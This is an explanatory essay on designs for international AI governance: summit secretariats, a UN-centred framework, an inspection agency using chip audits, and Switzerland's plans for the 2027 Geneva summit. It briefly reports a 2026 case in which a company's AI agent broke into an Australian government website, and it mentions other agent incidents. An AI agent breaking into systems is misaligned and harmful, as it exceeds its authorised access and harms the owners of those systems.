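Some governments would keep the summits informal and leave AI to existing regulators, in line with the Carolina Principles. The best case for this comes from Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who works on international digital policy. In *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026), he compared AI with engines. Over 200 years, governments and industries have developed thousands of technical, legal and social norms for engines, the machines they power, the roads those machines use and the people who operate them. No single institution governs all of this, and governments are still adapting the rules.

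Schneider thinks AI is too broad, and too dependent on where people use it, for any single institution to handle. He would rather build on existing forums, such as the OECD and the UN's Internet Governance Forum, than duplicate them.

There is also a political argument for informality. Velasco and colleagues favour more structure but concede that too many rules could discourage hosts and participants, and that governments' commitment matters more than any particular design.

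The engine comparison has a weakness that Schneider's own example helps show. He notes that countries have harmonised rules for aeroplanes more than rules for cars, because cars mostly stay in one place. A model that anyone can download crosses borders more easily than an aeroplane does. Aviation also has a standing UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, that sets common standards.

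He could reply that a body for aeroplanes does not cover all engines. He objects to one institution for everything, and he expects many more binding and non-binding rules for AI. He led the negotiations among 55 countries on a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which sets out principles that each country can apply through its own legal system. His argument is therefore compatible with a specialised body for frontier models, and people who use it to reject any new institution go further than he does.

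More seriously, an existing regulator such as a medicines agency can inspect a hospital's AI software at home but has no way to find out whether a developer abroad is training a dangerous model. In the prisoner's dilemma between countries, the chance of detecting a foreign breach could therefore stay close to zero even if many countries had competent regulators.

Informal diplomacy can at least move faster than the summit calendar. On 9 November 2026, Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting with governments and companies to support independent testing of models and better incident reporting. Libnanews' *Sicurezza internazionale dell'AI* (2026) reports that seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. According to the French presidency, developers committed to disclosing known risks and providing ways to shut models down. Tests are to cover misuse and loss of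 control, and results that are not sensitive are to go into a public directory.

This is more specific on severe risk than anything in the New Delhi Declaration, and the organisers did not need a secretariat to produce it. But the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Someone will have to run the directory, decide which results are too sensitive to publish and notice when a company submits nothing. If the participants are serious about it, they will need permanent staff, whether or not they call that staff a new body.

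### Giving the summits a small permanent team

Velasco and colleagues propose something between an informal series of summits and a large new organisation. They compare several ways of running each part of a summit and recommend one for each part.

| Element | Options they considered | Their recommendation | Practice in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Fixed rotation, bidding, turns by region, or joint hosting | Bidding with regional rotation, decided two years ahead | Governments volunteer; hosts known for 2027 and 2028 |
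| Secretariat | Host's own staff, a core team that stays on, or an independent office | A core team that stays on | None announced |
| Participants | The host's guests, fixed members, a fixed core plus guests, or every country | A core group on advanced AI and a wider group on its benefits | The host decides |
| Agenda | Host alone, parallel working groups, three hosts together, or a steering committee | Three hosts together, with a roadmap for several years | The host decides, with the next host as a partner for Geneva |
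| Frequency | Yearly with working groups, twice yearly, or yearly with an interim meeting | Yearly with an interim meeting | 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva |

The core team would keep records and pass knowledge from one host to the next. At the interim meetings, ministers and technical staff would review progress on earlier promises and discuss new research. The team could have put a draft of the Seoul risk thresholds on the agenda in Paris and reported which governments had commented on it.

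Such a record would also help in the assurance game, because a country that has kept its past promises gives others more reason to believe its next one. It would help much less in the prisoner's dilemma, because staff who record promises cannot tell whether a country is secretly breaking one.

The core group would handle the governance of advanced AI. In the memo, Velasco and colleagues suggest 15 countries and the EU as possible members, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. Leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps only as observers. Countries outside the group would join a second set of discussions, on how AI could serve the public. Any political declaration would focus on the core group's work.

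A core group of 16 participants could negotiate detailed rules, such as thresholds, more easily than 90 could. But 74 of the 89 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration would be outside the group, apart from any voice the EU gave its members. Their people would bear some of the risk of a dangerous model, while their governments would have little say over it. Velasco and colleagues accept that critics may see the group as a small club of rich countries deciding for everyone else, and they want its membership criteria reviewed regularly.

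The criteria would also have excluded Switzerland, the next host, because only core members could bid for a summit and Switzerland is not on the suggested list. Yet the same memo recommends neutral venues because the major AI powers are more likely to attend summits there.

Another problem is that hosts would keep the final say over what their summit produces, even though the core group set the agenda on advanced AI. A host that wanted to avoid a difficult subject could discuss it and publish nothing about it. The permanent team could only record the omission, which would mildly embarrass the host.

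It is also hard to decide where to base the team. The OECD has experience running AI initiatives, but China is not a member, so Chinese officials might distrust a team housed there. An independent office would need money and a negotiated mandate. International organisations usually start with a treaty, which creates a secretariat, which then organises meetings. The AI summits started with the meetings, so governments would have to negotiate the legal basis after inviting many more countries with different aims.

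Links with the AI safety institutes raise the same difficulty. Velasco and colleagues want regular contact so that ministers get technical advice, but warn that relying too heavily on the institutes' network could make China feel excluded. The team might avoid this by also inviting testers from outside the network to the interim meetings.

The longer planning period could itself become a problem. The three hosts would share an agenda, as in the EU, where successive presidencies jointly plan 18 months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 23-fold over those 18 months. Velasco and colleagues recommend updating the agenda as the technology changes, but this would help only if somebody had the authority to add an urgent subject at short notice.

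Velasco and colleagues published the memo on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. They wanted governments to name the next three hosts and start building a secretariat within six months. A year later, governments had named hosts for 2027 and 2028 but had announced no permanent team. The proposal is cheap, so cost alone probably doesn't explain the delay. Governments may prefer to design their own summits, or may not want anyone to keep a careful list of their promises.

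### Moving the work to the United Nations

The UN already has its scientific panel and the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It presents the Dialogue as a place for governments to build common approaches with companies, researchers and campaigners. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries took part in the first Dialogue, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Moving the summits' work to the UN would let every government take part without waiting for an invitation.

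The most detailed Chinese-led case for this is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several European universities. The paper builds on official Chinese proposals but isn't a statement of Chinese government policy.

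Zeng and his co-authors argue that AI's risks cross borders, so no country can avoid them or contain them with its own rules. They want a global framework centred on the UN to replace today's separate efforts. They also criticise export controls, which they say reduce countries' willingness to cooperate without stopping AI from spreading.

They cite a rise in recorded AI incidents, from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, as evidence of urgency. The OECD database behind these figures relies on news reports, so part of the increase probably reflects more news coverage of AI. The argument about borders doesn't depend on those numbers, and it has better support from a 2026 case in which an American company's agent broke into an Australian government website.

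The Chinese government has proposed its own principles in the Global AI Governance Initiative, and its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 adds measures on technical supervision, industry and international cooperation. China's domestic AI Safety Governance Framework also addresses the risk of losing control of the technology, although Chinese officials had dismissed American worries about runaway AI when the two governments met in 2024.

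China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its name suggests joint projects and shared technology more than inspections. It is unclear how the organisation would fit into a framework centred on the UN. It could become part of the UN system or one more forum in the patchwork that Zeng and his co-authors want to replace. Its value to the countries in the game would depend on whether its staff could examine developers in both China and the United States.

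China has an interest in moving the discussion to the UN, where it often works with the large Group of 77 developing countries and where the United States is easily outvoted. This doesn't make the argument for wider participation wrong, and many of those countries make it themselves.

American opposition is the main obstacle to moving the summits' work to the UN. The United States voted against the UN panel's membership in February 2026, a week before it took part in the New Delhi summit. If the UN replaced the summits, governments might lose the only regular AI meeting that has attracted both the United States and China along with dozens of other countries. Supporters of the UN can answer that American policy changes with elections, and that a UN body can keep working until a friendlier administration takes office, as the climate panel did.

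Another problem, according to Velasco and colleagues, is that agreements open to every country tend to be weaker because so many governments have to accept them. But the UN doesn't have to involve all its members in every decision. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, belongs to the UN system but has its own board and technical staff. A small technical body for AI could report to the General Assembly in the same way. It would be more legitimate than a club of AI powers, but the General Assembly would have to agree on its mandate first.

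### Creating an agency with inspectors

Only inspectors could directly address the situation in which racing alone has a payoff of 5. Belfield, who models his idea of counting chips on nuclear safeguards, proposes an International AI Agency to do this. It would share the benefits of AI research, develop common safeguards and check whether countries were following them.

The system would start with rules in each country. A developer would have to notify its government before training a model with more than about 10^26 calculations, a limit that would rise over time. The developer would later have to submit a risk assessment, much as a nuclear plant operator has to show that the plant is safe. The international agency would then check that governments were enforcing such rules.

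Auditors could begin with reports on how the largest data centres were being used. One technique is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use but not what it was calculating, so developers could protect their trade secrets. Inspectors might later visit the buildings to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

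As a penalty, Belfield also proposes an agreement under which only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. In the game, this could make *F* very large. If losing access to chips lowers a country's payoff by 10, inspectors need to catch only a tenth of breaches.

But the penalty would fall mainly on China. The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips, so they could withhold them from China much more easily than anyone could withhold them from the United States. In the simple game, both countries face the same penalty, and China has little reason to accept an unequal one. Belfield's plan also includes a joint project by the United States, its allies and companies to build frontier models, and leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase. Chinese officials could reasonably see the plan as an extension of the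 export controls they already oppose.

A fairer version would need a penalty that either power could impose on the other. For instance, either could respond to a breach by resuming the race, which would not require control over the chip supply. The two governments could also agree on equal inspections without making chip imports conditional on them. They might still refuse to let foreign inspectors near computers that their armed forces also use.

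Governments may not need an agency to notice the largest AI projects. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could use as much electricity as a city of a million people, and satellites can detect a data centre of that size. But they can't detect what the chips inside are doing, so a government could tell that its rival was building something large but not whether the rival was breaking an agreement.

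An agency that concentrated on training and public release would also have missed the best-known incidents of 2026, because OpenAI was testing some of the agents involved and using another for internal research. A data centre report would have shown only that the chips were in use. The agency would also need rules on incidents and internal use, and staff who understood how AI agents behave.

Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. Even two years is six doublings at the four-month rate. He proposes starting with small steps, and governments have already taken the first two, since institutes now test frontier models and belong to a network. He expected governments to develop safeguards next, through the AI summits. The New Delhi Declaration contains none, so progress on his 2024 plan has stalled well before monitoring or inspections.

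Supporters can fairly argue that because an inspection system takes a long time to build, work on it should start early. A pilot inspection of one data centre in each of two countries would show whether the technical methods worked, without committing anyone to a permanent agency. Critics can reply that the pilot would be voluntary, like most of the arrangements governments already have. An inspection power becomes useful only when a country has to admit inspectors at a time it finds inconvenient.

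### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

The Geneva summit's theme will be "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are using AI to promote prosperity and ensuring that AI is used in a trustworthy, responsible and safe way. Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reports that Swiss officials also want "stable and effective processes" for international discussions on governing AI. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, the federal communications office hopes the work and results of the series will carry over from one summit to the next.

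These aims are close to what the Oxford memo recommends, but they could mean anything from a permanent secretariat to a shared folder of documents. The plans published so far do not include any new body. The Swiss Federal Council says it wants partnerships and initiatives that last beyond the summit, but it has not yet named any. Its cost estimate is for the main event, so a permanent team would need other funding.

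Switzerland has arranged several ways for outside experts to contribute. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications is advertising "Road to Geneva", a series of events and consultations before the summit, open to governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Fabiola Gianotti, the summit's coordinator, will help shape its scientific direction and encourage new initiatives. The Federal Council has ruled out letting sponsors influence the agenda or political results, which is sensible given how much of the New Delhi summit concerned investment.

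According to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), participants in an early consultation wanted the 2027 Geneva AI summit to leave behind open infrastructure that outsiders could audit and tools that would remain useful afterwards. These could help a small country test an AI system without building everything itself, but they would not give it access to an unreleased frontier model.

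The Swiss government also has its own goals. *Geneva as a stage*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), lists three: contributing to AI governance, strengthening Geneva as a centre for cooperation and presenting Switzerland as a place for AI innovation. The innovation goal could draw time and attention towards investors. The goal of strengthening Geneva gives Switzerland a good reason to want a permanent office, since the city would be an obvious place for it.

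The summit's timing could help connect the separate forums. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reports that it will take place alongside AI for Good, a yearly UN event on uses of the technology. The UN's second Global Dialogue meets in New York a month earlier, and Britain will hold the G20 presidency that year. Libnanews reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI to be a leading subject at the G20 and has offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The same officials could take a single proposal, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, through all these meetings, but they might instead spend the year negotiating a slightly different declaration for each.

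Some Swiss politicians want much more, including the Green member of parliament Gerhard Andrey. In a November 2026 *Parldigi direkt* column on inside-it.ch, he called for an international agreement on extreme risks and for independent testing of AI. He wants Geneva to host negotiations on rules for critical AI, as Basel does for large banks. He also proposes that Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity test AI models, much as the country's Spiez Laboratory tests chemical and biological substances.

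Members of every party group have backed a motion in the Swiss parliament asking for this level of ambition and the money to support it. Andrey reports that the Federal Council, after some hesitation, has recommended accepting the motion. Parliament could then pay for a Swiss testing laboratory whatever the summit decides. The laboratory, like Britain's institute, would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased American or Chinese model.
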